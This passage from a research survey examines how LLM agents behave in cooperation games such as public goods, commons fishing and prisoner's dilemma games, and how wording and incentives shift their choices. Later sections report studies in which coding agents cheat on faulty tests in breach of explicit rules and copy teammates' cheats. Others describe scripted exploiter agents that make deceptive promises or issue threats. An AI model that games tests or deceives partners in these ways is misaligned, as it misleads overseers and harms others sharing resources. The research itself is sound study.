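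Selfish calculation doesn't explain this, however. A player ends up with more points by keeping them at all three multipliers, and the players knew which round was last, so a purely selfish player should never contribute. The models may have been weighing their own loss against the group's gain, or they may simply contribute more readily when the returns look good. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a higher multiplier both reduces the contributor's loss and increases the benefit to the others. The paper shows the cooperation rates only as curves, each averaged over six to ten runs of models that are now old.

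*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) also varied the return on contributions, from 0.4 to 0.8 per unit given, using Mistral, Qwen and Llama models. It analyzed whether its other experimental changes worked equally well at each return, and found that they did. For example, asking agents what they expected of others had a similar effect at every return. This doesn't show whether the agents contributed more when the return was higher.

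Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number doesn't change any player's best choice.

### Making a disaster more likely

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, found that newer models responded much less to incentives. It used the rules of Milinski's climate experiment with students. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the group pays in less than 120 units in total, the players risk losing what they have left.

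When the risk is 50 per cent, players get the same average payoff whether they each contribute 20 units to meet the target or all contribute nothing. A group that wants the highest average payoff should therefore contribute nothing when the risk is lower and exactly meet the target when it is higher. Contributing nothing is also a Nash equilibrium at every risk below 100 per cent, because no player can reach the target alone.

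Huynh and colleagues ran ten games for each model at eleven levels of risk, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six copies of the same model played each game. In further games, they used more neutral wording and told each agent that only its own final cash payoff mattered to it. The table gives the average amount each agent paid over the game.

| Model | Ordinary prompt: no risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | Told only own cash matters: no risk | 10% risk | 90% risk |
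|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the ordinary prompt, four of the five models paid about the same at every risk above zero, whereas Milinski's students reached the target far more often when the risk was high. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when there was no risk at all, which cost the agent money and helped nobody. A strong dislike of risk might explain paying 20 units to avoid even a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, but it can't explain paying when there was no risk.

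When asked directly, the models usually identified the more profitable option. In separate calls during the game, Huynh and colleagues asked one agent in each group whether it would earn more on average by contributing 2 every round and reaching the target, or by contributing nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was always right, Gemini was right 99 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 per cent. All three changed their answers as the risk changed. Yet the agents that answered contributed an average of 20.1 units at 10 per cent risk and 20.3 at 90 per cent. Poor arithmetic can't easily explain this, although the question set out a comparison that the agents had to make for themselves when they played.

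Agents can also reach the target reliably while contributing far more than they need to. Gemini and Grok both reached it in every game with the ordinary prompt, but Gemini's agents kept an average of 20 units and Grok's only 5. Grok's pools usually reached the target of 120 units by about round seven, but each agent then contributed another 13 units on average. Qwen's agents contributed 2 units in nearly every round and then usually nothing in the last, so they missed the target in 108 of 110 games.

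Most of the models responded more to the other players than to the risk. In another test, Huynh and colleagues put one model alongside five programs that always contributed 0, 2 or 4 units. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in the model's contributions. The risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 per cent. For a player that always made the most profitable choice, risk would have explained half.

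Even so, Qwen and Grok kept paying after the target was safe or out of reach. The prompt listed every past payment but not the running total, so the models may have failed to add them up.

### When the future matters less

Researchers can also change the incentive to cooperate by changing how likely a game is to continue. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, did this in prisoner's dilemma tournaments. When the chance of the game ending after each round rose from 10 to 25 per cent, Google's Gemini became less forgiving, and at 75 per cent it always defected. OpenAI's model instead became more forgiving at 25 per cent and always cooperated at 75 per cent, even though it then had the least to gain from a partner's goodwill. In the more recent tests by Tewolde and colleagues, changing the chance of another round made little difference to cooperation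 in repeated games.

Models also differ in how well they adjust to a resource. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulated fishing communities whose stock regrew either slowly or quickly. Agents had to learn from experience how their fishing affected the stock, and could starve if they caught too little. With fast regrowth, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted close to the limit of 50 rounds, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups typically lasted about 30. DeepSeek-R1 quickly adjusted how much fishing it proposed and cautiously raised the amount late in the run, while GPT-4o's proposals hardly changed. Some groups that started out altruistic starved even though the lake could have fed them, so a fixed habit of restraint could itself be a mistake in this setting.

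When the model and prompt are fixed, behaviour follows incentives only partly, and some models follow them much more closely than others. Models seem to respond best when the prompt makes the effect of a change in incentives obvious, and worst when they have to compare uncertain outcomes or work out consequences over many rounds. This is still a hypothesis, because no experiment has varied how obvious the effect is while keeping the payoffs the same.

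Changing the stated goal can matter far more than changing the payoffs. Raising the risk of disaster from 10 to 90 per cent changed Claude Haiku 4.5's payments by less than one unit. With no risk and the same neutral wording, telling it that only its own cash mattered cut its payments from 18 units to 0.3.

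## How much do the results depend on wording, persona and scenario?

The description of a game sometimes matters more than its payoffs. In one 2026 experiment, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98 per cent of rounds when its prompt described its character in a short paragraph, and in 23 per cent when the prompt used a bulleted list. The same change barely affected another model, and other changes to the prompt affected GPT-5.2 much less.

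Researchers test for such effects by changing a game's description while keeping its actions, payoffs and length the same, then checking whether behaviour changes. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about the stated payoffs should defect under every description. The lake game is a less strict test because both restraint and a race to catch the last fish can be stable. A friendly description might lead each agent to expect restraint from the others, which would be a good reason to fish less.

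### One persona in three layouts

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times for each version of the prompt. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. A lone defector got 5 and the other player got nothing. The prompt gave both copies the same persona, a strategic player who maximizes its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona as a paragraph, a list or a table. In separate tests, they changed how the prompt described the game or formatted the record of past rounds.

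The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. Differences marked with an asterisk could be due to chance.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

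The team's earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports a difference of only about 1 point between the paragraph and list versions of DeepSeek's persona. The table above instead shows the largest difference from three comparisons.

The three layouts are not perfectly equivalent. The paragraph mentions staying competitive at the end of a longer sentence, while the list puts "Stay strategic and competitive" on its own line, and GPT-5.2 may have reacted partly to this emphasis. Even so, most researchers would treat the two versions as interchangeable and wouldn't think to report which one they used.

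The descriptions of the game differ in content as well as tone. In the moral version, the options are to cooperate fairly or to exploit the other person, and Ye and colleagues found that this wording raised cooperation. Another version calls cooperation "safer but vulnerable" and defection "riskier". This is misleading, because a defector gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects.

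Ye and colleagues also tested whether interaction between agents magnifies the effect of wording. They had each model play against four simple programs: one that copied the model's previous move, one that chose at random, one that always cooperated and one that always defected. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these programs and by 75 points against a copy of itself. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude and Gemini, by 46 and 29 points, but 9 points smaller for DeepSeek.

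Retaliation could produce this magnification, because one player's defection may provoke the other's. But the comparison probably overstates retaliation's effect. When a model plays its copy, both players get the new layout rather than just one. Three of the four programs also ignore what the model does, so retaliation can't build up. A better comparison would use only the program that copies the model's last move.

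### Who the other players are

The story in the prompt strongly affected how often older models cooperated. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) took cooperation rates from the charts in a 2024 paper by Lorè and Heydari, who had run 300 trials for each combination of model, game and story. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated when the prompt described a meeting between chief executives, but it cooperated in 98.7 per cent of trials when the prompt described friends looking for a compromise. The same change of story raised the rate from 3 to 91 per cent for Llama 2 and from 9 to 32 per cent for GPT-3.5.

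GPT-3.5's reaction was smaller partly because it responded less to the payoffs. In another of the games, cooperating gave the higher payoff whatever the other player did. GPT-4 always cooperated in that game under both stories, but GPT-3.5 cooperated only 19 per cent of the time under the business story. The friendship story also gives the players a purpose, compromise, that the business story lacks, so a model that follows it may be pursuing a different goal rather than misreading the game.

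Moral stories raise the same difficulty. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann et al., 2025) introduced MoralSim, a set of prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games in which the more profitable choice also breaks an ethical norm. None of the models tested acted morally throughout. Their choices depended on the game, the moral story, the opponent's behaviour and whether the agent's own survival was at risk. Acting differently when the story changes isn't necessarily a flaw, because an agent that cares about the harm described has a reason to do so. It is more worrying that a model may respect a norm in one game and break it in another.

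*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* varied the relationships between the agents fishing at the lake. The researchers told agents how favourably they regarded each other, how far they trusted each other's statements or how they responded to each other's proposals, and instructed them to take this into account. With three agents, groups with entirely positive relationships clearly outscored groups with entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and relationship type. The agents may have been responding sensibly, because an agent that distrusts its neighbours has reason to doubt that they will hold back.

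Even telling groups that all their relationships were neutral lowered their scores in 11 of the 12 combinations, compared with telling them nothing about relationships. Adding the word "neutral" therefore doesn't give researchers a neutral baseline. Describing the relationships as positive, rather than saying nothing, raised some models' scores and lowered others'. In groups of five, GPT-4.1's score hardly changed, while Llama-3.3-70B gained up to 41 points on the paper's combined score.

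### Fish, grass, clean water and trash

The lake, pasture and river scenarios in GovSim have the same payoffs, but groups running on the same model often last much longer in one than in another. The story clearly matters, but these results don't show which part of it. Agents may focus more on profit when they play factory owners than when they play fishermen. The river is also harder to reason about, because agents choose how much to produce rather than how much of the shared resource, clean water, to use up. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the factories but having them draw water directly from the river, which would make the arithmetic as simple as at the lake.

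The trash game that Curvo and colleagues built from the lake game shows an even larger difference. Of the 11 models they tested in both games, three lasted the full year in every run of the lake game. Eight did so in the trash game, where agents sharing a house had to remove trash before it piled up. The amounts they removed varied more erratically from month to month, and they discussed taking turns, which never came up in the lake game.

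Curvo and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. But a habit of naming large numbers could also explain much of it, since large numbers do harm only in the lake scenario. The agents' turn-taking is better evidence that the story itself mattered, because it resembles how people share household chores.

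Curvo and colleagues also translated the lake game into Japanese, expecting the language's association with a more collectivist culture to encourage cooperation. They concluded that the translation made no significant difference. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted the year, GPT-4o lasted 11 months instead of 12, and GPT-4o-mini still failed in the first month. But the average catch per agent did change, falling from 119 tons to 86 for DeepSeek-V3 and rising from 71 to 87 for GPT-4o.

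### Pre-filled answers

Software that agents use often contains suggested values, or defaults. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested such defaults in a one-round commons game. Four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens. Each token is worth less as the group takes more, and nothing if the group's total exceeds 92. The group does best when each player takes about 11.5 tokens, but at the Nash equilibrium each takes about 18.4.

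One default was 26 tokens. This makes little sense for anyone, because if four players accept it, they take 104 tokens in total and ruin the resource. The table shows the probability that a model chose 26 under four wordings of the default.

| Wording | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "you can change it if you want" | 98% | 27% | 27% | 1% |
| "you may keep it or choose another" | 92% | 88% | 90% | 0% |
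| "select whatever number you prefer" | 97% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| "The system suggests 26" | 100% | 38% | 90% | 0% |

Across all seven models and six default values, a default raised the probability that a model chose that value by an average of 42 percentage points under the most permissive wording and 70 under the two strongest. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that how strongly a default attracts a model depends mainly on the wording rather than the model. This is true of Qwen, but GPT-5.1 nearly always accepted a default of 26 and Llama almost never did, regardless of wording.

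Every version began with a line such as "Your extraction this round: 26", which a model could take for a decision already made. The GPT models also ran with reasoning off, so they could not first work out what would happen if everyone accepted the default. Defaults might matter less with reasoning on.

### Larger and smaller payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number is a clean test because game theory predicts that it will have no effect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 games of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in five languages, with penalties as payoffs. In the basic version, each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to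 1,000, and told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish.

The last two columns show how many percentage points more often the "cooperative" agents cooperated than the "selfish" ones. A negative number means the "cooperative" agents cooperated less often.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across the factors | Persona effect, factors up to 0.1 | Persona effect, factors of 0.25 and above |
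|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40–49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | −44 | −30 |

The scale affected all five models by more than chance would explain, and the largest changes came with penalties below 1. Surprisingly, Qwen and Grok cooperated more at every scale when told that they were selfish, and the other three did so when the penalties were very small. Han and colleagues say that their data don't establish why.

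The models may have treated the penalties as points to collect. A selfish player should then choose the option labeled cooperation in the study, because it yields 10 points instead of 6 against a defector and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator. A cooperative player should choose the other option, because two players collect 12 points between them if they both choose it, but only 4 if they both choose the first. This would produce the reversal in the table. The mistake is especially easy to make with the Arabic and Chinese prompts, which list penalties but tell the agent to maximize its reward.

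If this explanation is right, some of the measured cooperation was an attempt to win. Asking the agent before each game which outcome is best for it would help to settle this. The faulty translations also make it hard to compare languages. The most cooperative language differed from model to model, but Han and colleagues rightly treat the five versions as different prompts rather than as evidence about culture.

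### People react to descriptions too

People also play the same game differently when its name changes. Eriksson and Strimling reported in 2014 that people contributed more to a public goods game called the Teamwork Game than to the same game called the Taxation Game. When the game had no name, people who thought of teamwork or taxation on their own contributed about as much as people who had seen the matching name. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, who gave a prisoner's dilemma either a community-oriented or a market-oriented name.

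Sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has failed to understand a game. The size of the effect may still differ between models and people. Montero-Porras and colleagues report that defaults shifted models at least as much as they had shifted people in a similar commons game. In the human experiment, the effect faded over later rounds once the default was gone, but a one-round test can't show whether the same would happen with models.

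Comparisons of payoff size are harder to interpret. According to Han and colleagues, larger stakes affect human cooperation, but usually only modestly. A thousand times more money changes what people can buy, while for the models in these games it was only a larger number in the prompt.

### What survives rewording

Some findings do hold when the wording changes. The contrast between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini largely survived when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their public goods game as a story. This was a useful check because their ordinary prompt may have influenced the models. It included the name "public goods game", which is familiar from textbooks, and the instruction "Reason deeply about the best strategy" for choosing a group. But the two models were the most and least cooperative in the study, so the check is little evidence about the models between them, because a much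 smaller effect could change their order.

Differences between conditions may generally be more stable than cooperation rates. If a prompt makes a model more generous overall, it may do so both with and without discussion, leaving the effect of discussion intact. Researchers can't assume this, because the persona effect in Han and colleagues' games reversed for Claude and Gemini when only the size of the penalties changed.

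A cooperation rate of 60 per cent from one prompt is therefore an estimate for that prompt, and running it more times doesn't show how the rate would change with other wordings. Suppose the standard deviation of cooperation is 20 points between reasonable wordings and 10 points between runs of the same wording. With W wordings and R runs of each, the standard error of the average is √(20²/W + 10²/(WR)). A hundred runs of one wording give an error of about 20 points, while ten runs of each of ten wordings give about 6. Most of the studies of commons games put nearly all their runs into one wording per scenario, so their error bars leave out the variation between wordings, which may be the largest source of error.

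No study can vary everything. Ye and colleagues suggest concentrating on the details that could undermine a study's particular claim, trying more than two versions of each, and testing several families of models before drawing conclusions about language models in general. In a commons game, researchers should first vary the layout of the instructions, the persona (including having none), the stated goal and the story. They should report results for each version separately, because averages can hide large effects. When Han and colleagues averaged results across their five models, cooperation varied by 15 points across payoff scales, but Grok's varied by 64.

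Readers could judge surprising results more easily if studies published their prompts, tested whether the agents understood the payoffs, and reported the number of unreadable answers. Ye et al. and Han et al. both record unreadable answers as defection after repeated failures, so without that number, a model confused by the layout could look selfish.

Robustness checks need repeating as well. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents. In their May paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts strengthened the clustering of like-minded agents, while changing how often they were active had no significant effect. In the October paper, how often GPT-5.2 agents were active had a significant effect on clustering, but the number of posts they saw did not.

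## What happens when an exploiter joins a cooperating group?

The resource usually runs out sooner, but the other agents may still be cooperating. An exploiter is an agent that takes advantage of others' restraint, whether it was told to or chose to. In the commons experiments, one exploiter may do most of the damage by itself. The best evidence that bad conduct spreads comes from a different kind of task, in which agents copied a teammate's cheating.

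### Three ways to empty the lake

Suppose that four agents at the lake each take 10 tons and a newcomer takes 40. That leaves 20 tons, which double to 40. If the four then take their usual 10 tons each, they empty the lake. This is a lone drain, in which one agent's overuse makes the usual catch unsafe and the others don't adjust.

In a cascade, the other agents start taking more too. They may be retaliating, trying to get some fish before the lake is empty, or copying the exploiter's unpunished behavior. Because catches are simultaneous, the others can respond to the exploiter a month later at the earliest. Identical agents may also overharvest in the same month because they reason alike, without another agent triggering it.

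Survival time can't distinguish these cases. That takes a record of what each agent harvested each month, and most published results are group averages.

### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents share a fishery for three months, then added a fifth that knew nothing of what had happened before. They prompted it to care only about making money, not about whether any fish were left, and to be "willing to take risks and break the rules". The number of runs that lasted the year fell from eight in fifteen (53.3 per cent) to five (33.3 per cent).

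| Setting | Full-year runs, standard game | Full-year runs, with newcomer | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 12 months in both |
| Pasture | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.6 → 4.4 months |
| River | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 9.2 → 3.4 months |

A difference of three runs could easily be due to chance. The newcomer also wasn't the only change, because the four original agents got a new prompt saying that they cared about their village and its people. Nor can the newcomer have caused every failure. The average and spread of the river groups' survival times are possible only if at least two of the five groups had collapsed by the end of month three, before the newcomer arrived. The pasture provides better evidence of harm, since all five groups there collapsed in the month the newcomer arrived or the month after.

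In some runs, the group talked the newcomer into restraint. In one conversation, another agent raised the 40 tons that a newcomer called Luke had just caught from the lake. Luke conceded that it had been "more aggressive" and offered to discuss a sustainable plan. Luke could have agreed to this while still wanting only money, because taking 10 tons a month from month four to month twelve yields 90 tons, while emptying a full lake at once yields about 60.

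### Exploiters that follow a script

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, replaced one of four GovSim agents with an exploiter of a chosen type. They defined six types:

- Greedy exploitation: taking more than a fair share.
- Strategic deception: making cooperative promises while planning to break them.
- Threat: frightening the others into giving up resources.
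- Punishment: harming rule-breakers and competitors, even at a cost to itself.
- First-mover advantage: grabbing early, so that the others have to accept what is left.
- Panic buying: overusing the resource for fear that the others will do so first.

Before each game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five twelve-month plans for the chosen type, with a harvest and a message for every month. It threw out plans that didn't fit and kept the one that scored best on qualities such as payoff and persuasiveness. After each month it revised the rest of the plan. The table averages the results over all six types.

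| Model | Survival without exploiter | Survival with exploiter | Over-usage (harvests above the limit), without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 months | 6.0 months | 0% → 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 months | 5.2 months | 0% → 34% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10 months | 3.5 months | 8% → 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8 months | 2.0 months | 34% → 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 months | 4.6 months | 24% → 31% |
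| Mistral-7B | 1 month | 1 month | 43% → 80% |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarize this as twelve stable rounds without an exploiter and collapse within one to seven rounds with one. But only the two GPT models were stable without an exploiter, and a fifth of the GPT-5-mini groups lasted the year even with one. Mistral-7B's groups ruined the resource in the first month with no exploiter present. Groups collapsed fastest with greedy and first-mover agents and lasted longest with deceptive and punishing ones.

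The exploiters didn't always take enough to make collapse inevitable. Under one greedy plan, the exploiter takes 25 tons a month. If the other three agents keep taking 10 each, the lake is empty in month four. If they cut back to 8, the group takes 49 tons and the lake refills every month. Each of the three would then catch 96 tons over the year instead of 120, which is unfair but far better than an empty lake. The others can offset an exploiter's catch unless it takes more than 50 tons from a full lake.

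The over-usage figures roughly indicate whether the other agents also exceeded the limit. The exploiter makes a quarter of all harvests, so it alone could account for GPT-5-mini's 17 per cent. It can't account for all of GPT-4.1-mini's 34 per cent, so some of the other agents must have overharvested too. They may have been retaliating, panicking or sticking to a catch that was no longer safe.

### Does defection spread?

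Most exploiters in this research were told to exploit, so the experiments can show how much damage an exploiter does but not how often one would appear. Some agents exploited without being told to, such as the GPT-4o-mini agents that overfished in Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, also studied agents that defected on their own. In their public goods game, groups of only Qwen Plus agents contributed nothing, and Grok 3 agents contributed in only 16 per cent of their decisions. But when one Qwen agent joined four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents and they could all talk, 99.5 per cent of the group's decisions over twenty rounds were contributions. Qwen made a fifth of those decisions, so under the majority's influence it must have contributed almost every time.

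Groups of five different models did worse if they included Qwen. The cooperation rate in groups with Qwen was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower without a manager to punish free-riders than with one. When Qwen and Grok were in the same group, both drifted towards contributing nothing by round 20. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can cope with one defector but not two. Yet two agents make 40 per cent of a group's decisions, so Qwen and Grok could have produced the whole decline without any other agent copying them. But the researchers counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so they would have missed a cooperative agent cutting its contribution from 20 tokens to 1.

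Retaliation is easier to see in small groups that play for a long time. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two or three copies of a model play up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time when it saw two past rounds and 20.6 per cent when it saw 80. Liu and colleagues explain that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and a long record keeps both visible to the agents. When they replaced the record with an invented cooperative one of the same length, much of the cooperation returned. This is good evidence that agents react to past defections rather than just getting confused by long prompts. However, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more in 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

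People who play a series of prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round often cooperate at first and defect near the end, and their first defection comes earlier as they gain experience. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, looked for this pattern in societies of five agents that played ten-round games in pairs without knowing who their partners were. The models, all with 7 to 12 billion parameters, didn't follow it cleanly and often defected early or switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting.

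Jung and colleagues also told some agents to be resilient cooperators. When only two of the five agents had this instruction, those two defected earlier than they did in a society where all five had it. The difference ranged from one round for Qwen3-8B to more than six for Gemma. Less cooperative partners therefore led even agents told to resist defection to defect sooner. But the prompt allowed brief retaliation after a partner's defection, so some of these agents were following their instructions when they defected.

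How the agents without the instruction responded to cooperators depended on the type of model. Among reasoning models, having two resilient cooperators in the group delayed the others' first defection by about 0.6 rounds. Among the two models without built-in reasoning, the first defection came about 1.4 rounds earlier, as if the agents were targeting the cooperators.

*MASTOC-LLM* (Tuoti, 2026) simulates three herders on a shared pasture and names "Defection Cascade" as one of four recurring patterns of collapse. Another, "Overshoot-Panic", sounds more like herders misjudging the grass and then rushing for what remains. In preliminary runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and a DeepSeek-R1 model, the onset of collapse depended on memory and communication. Tuoti's description doesn't define the patterns or say how often each occurred, so we can't tell from it how common cascades are.

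### Defecting at the same moment

Agents can all defect at once, unlike in a cascade, where one defects first. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents that can talk to each other settle on the same strategy and then "all defect at the same time", which sharply reduces their rewards. Anthropic attributes this to low variance, meaning that copies of a model in similar situations tend to do the same thing. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name.

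Low variance among agents makes a sudden collapse more likely. If five agents each had an independent 10 per cent chance of defecting in a given round, all five would defect together about once in 100,000 rounds. If they always made the same choice, it would happen about once in ten rounds. Yuan and colleagues' river groups seem to have collapsed this way, sharing out the whole stock in one round after long restraint.

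Simultaneous defection has other possible causes. A known last round gives every player a reason to defect at the same time, but Anthropic doesn't report which round the defection happened in. Agents that can talk might also plan it or react to the same message. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they'll have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

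The strongest causal evidence that exploitation spreads comes from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In many of the 17 experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, and Vaid changed only what that record contained.

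When Vaid added one cheat marked as accepted to the record, the cheating rate rose from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, though other Claude models or set-ups may give different results. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating passes between agents. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study.

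Agents took the acceptance of a cheat partly as permission to copy it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Agents also learned a method from seeing the cheat, which may be why rejection offered only limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

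Vaid then planted one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This contrast is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because Vaid didn't choose which of the other agents would cheat. Seeing honest teammates fail the test also raised cheating somewhat, even when there was no cheat to copy. On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

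Vaid planted the first cheat in most, but not all, of the experiments. In teams that began with an empty record, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 7 per cent of agents working alone. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling the teams that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

Cheating on a test differs from overharvesting in ways that could affect how each spreads. The coding agents broke an explicit rule, whereas GovSim's agents may take as much as they like. An honest coder couldn't pass the faulty test, while a restrained fisher still earns a good income. Agents at the lake also don't need an example to learn how to take more fish. When one coder cheated, the others' tasks didn't change, so the other coders had no reason to retaliate or to grab something before it ran out. Agents at the lake also have those reasons, which could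 make overharvesting spread more easily than cheating, but Vaid's results can't show whether it does.

A similar experiment at the lake could compare two groups that lose the same number of fish, one to an exploiter and the other to a storm, so that both face the same stock the next month. If the agents took more fish after the exploiter than after the storm, defection would have spread. If they took the same amount, the exploiter would have harmed the group only by removing fish. Nobody appears to have tried this yet.

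## Does copying successful agents drive cooperation out?

In simulations where users copy the assistants that earn the most, cooperation usually breaks down when assistants interact in large groups, but often survives when they interact in pairs or groups of four. If users see that greedier assistants earn more and switch to them, the population becomes greedier even if no assistant changes its behaviour.

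*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this kind of selection with arithmetic problems instead of a shared resource. Twenty agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and each token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote cost 1 unit. At first the agents wrote about 309 tokens per answer, so a typical agent lost about 209 units a round and used up its starting balance of 1,000 by the fifth round. Software replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one whose instructions were an altered copy of a profitable agent's.

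In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent over 25 rounds because agents that skipped their working were cheaper to run. Nobody had told the agents how the market paid them or whether their answers were right, so they can't have been deliberately exploiting the rules. When agents were replaced at random rather than by copying successful ones, accuracy did not fall, so the rewriting of instructions can't explain the decline.

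### Invasion and stability

A strategy invades a population if a few newcomers using it earn more than the residents and others start to copy them. The population is stable if newcomers earn less and their strategy dies out.

Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Over 1,000 rounds, a constant defector beats a tit-for-tat player by 1,004 points to 999, but two tit-for-tat players earn 3,000 each. If one defector joins eleven tit-for-tat players and everyone plays everyone, the defector collects about 11,000 points and each of the others about 31,000. The defector wins every match but has the lowest total, so agents that copy the highest scorers won't adopt its strategy.

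A group of twelve constant defectors is also stable if one switches to tit-for-tat, because the switcher then earns slightly less than the rest. If two switch, they earn about 13,000 each, compared with 11,000 for the defectors, and tit-for-tat spreads. The strategies a population settles on can therefore depend on its initial mix.

### Users who copy better earners

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and colleagues applied this idea to groups. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini describe strategies for a commons game, a public goods game and a collective-risk game. Half the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and half for a "Selfish" one, using words such as "opportunistic". Each model then turned its own descriptions into code. This produced 9,216 strategies, 512 for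 each combination of model, attitude and game.

Each game lasts 20 rounds, and in each round an agent either cooperates or defects. Agents learn how many of the others cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones, and they can't communicate.

The simulation has 512 users, each with an assistant defined by a model and an attitude. In every generation, each user's assistant plays four games in randomly drawn groups. User i then compares payoffs with a random user j and copies j's model and attitude with probability

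1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_j − π_i)))

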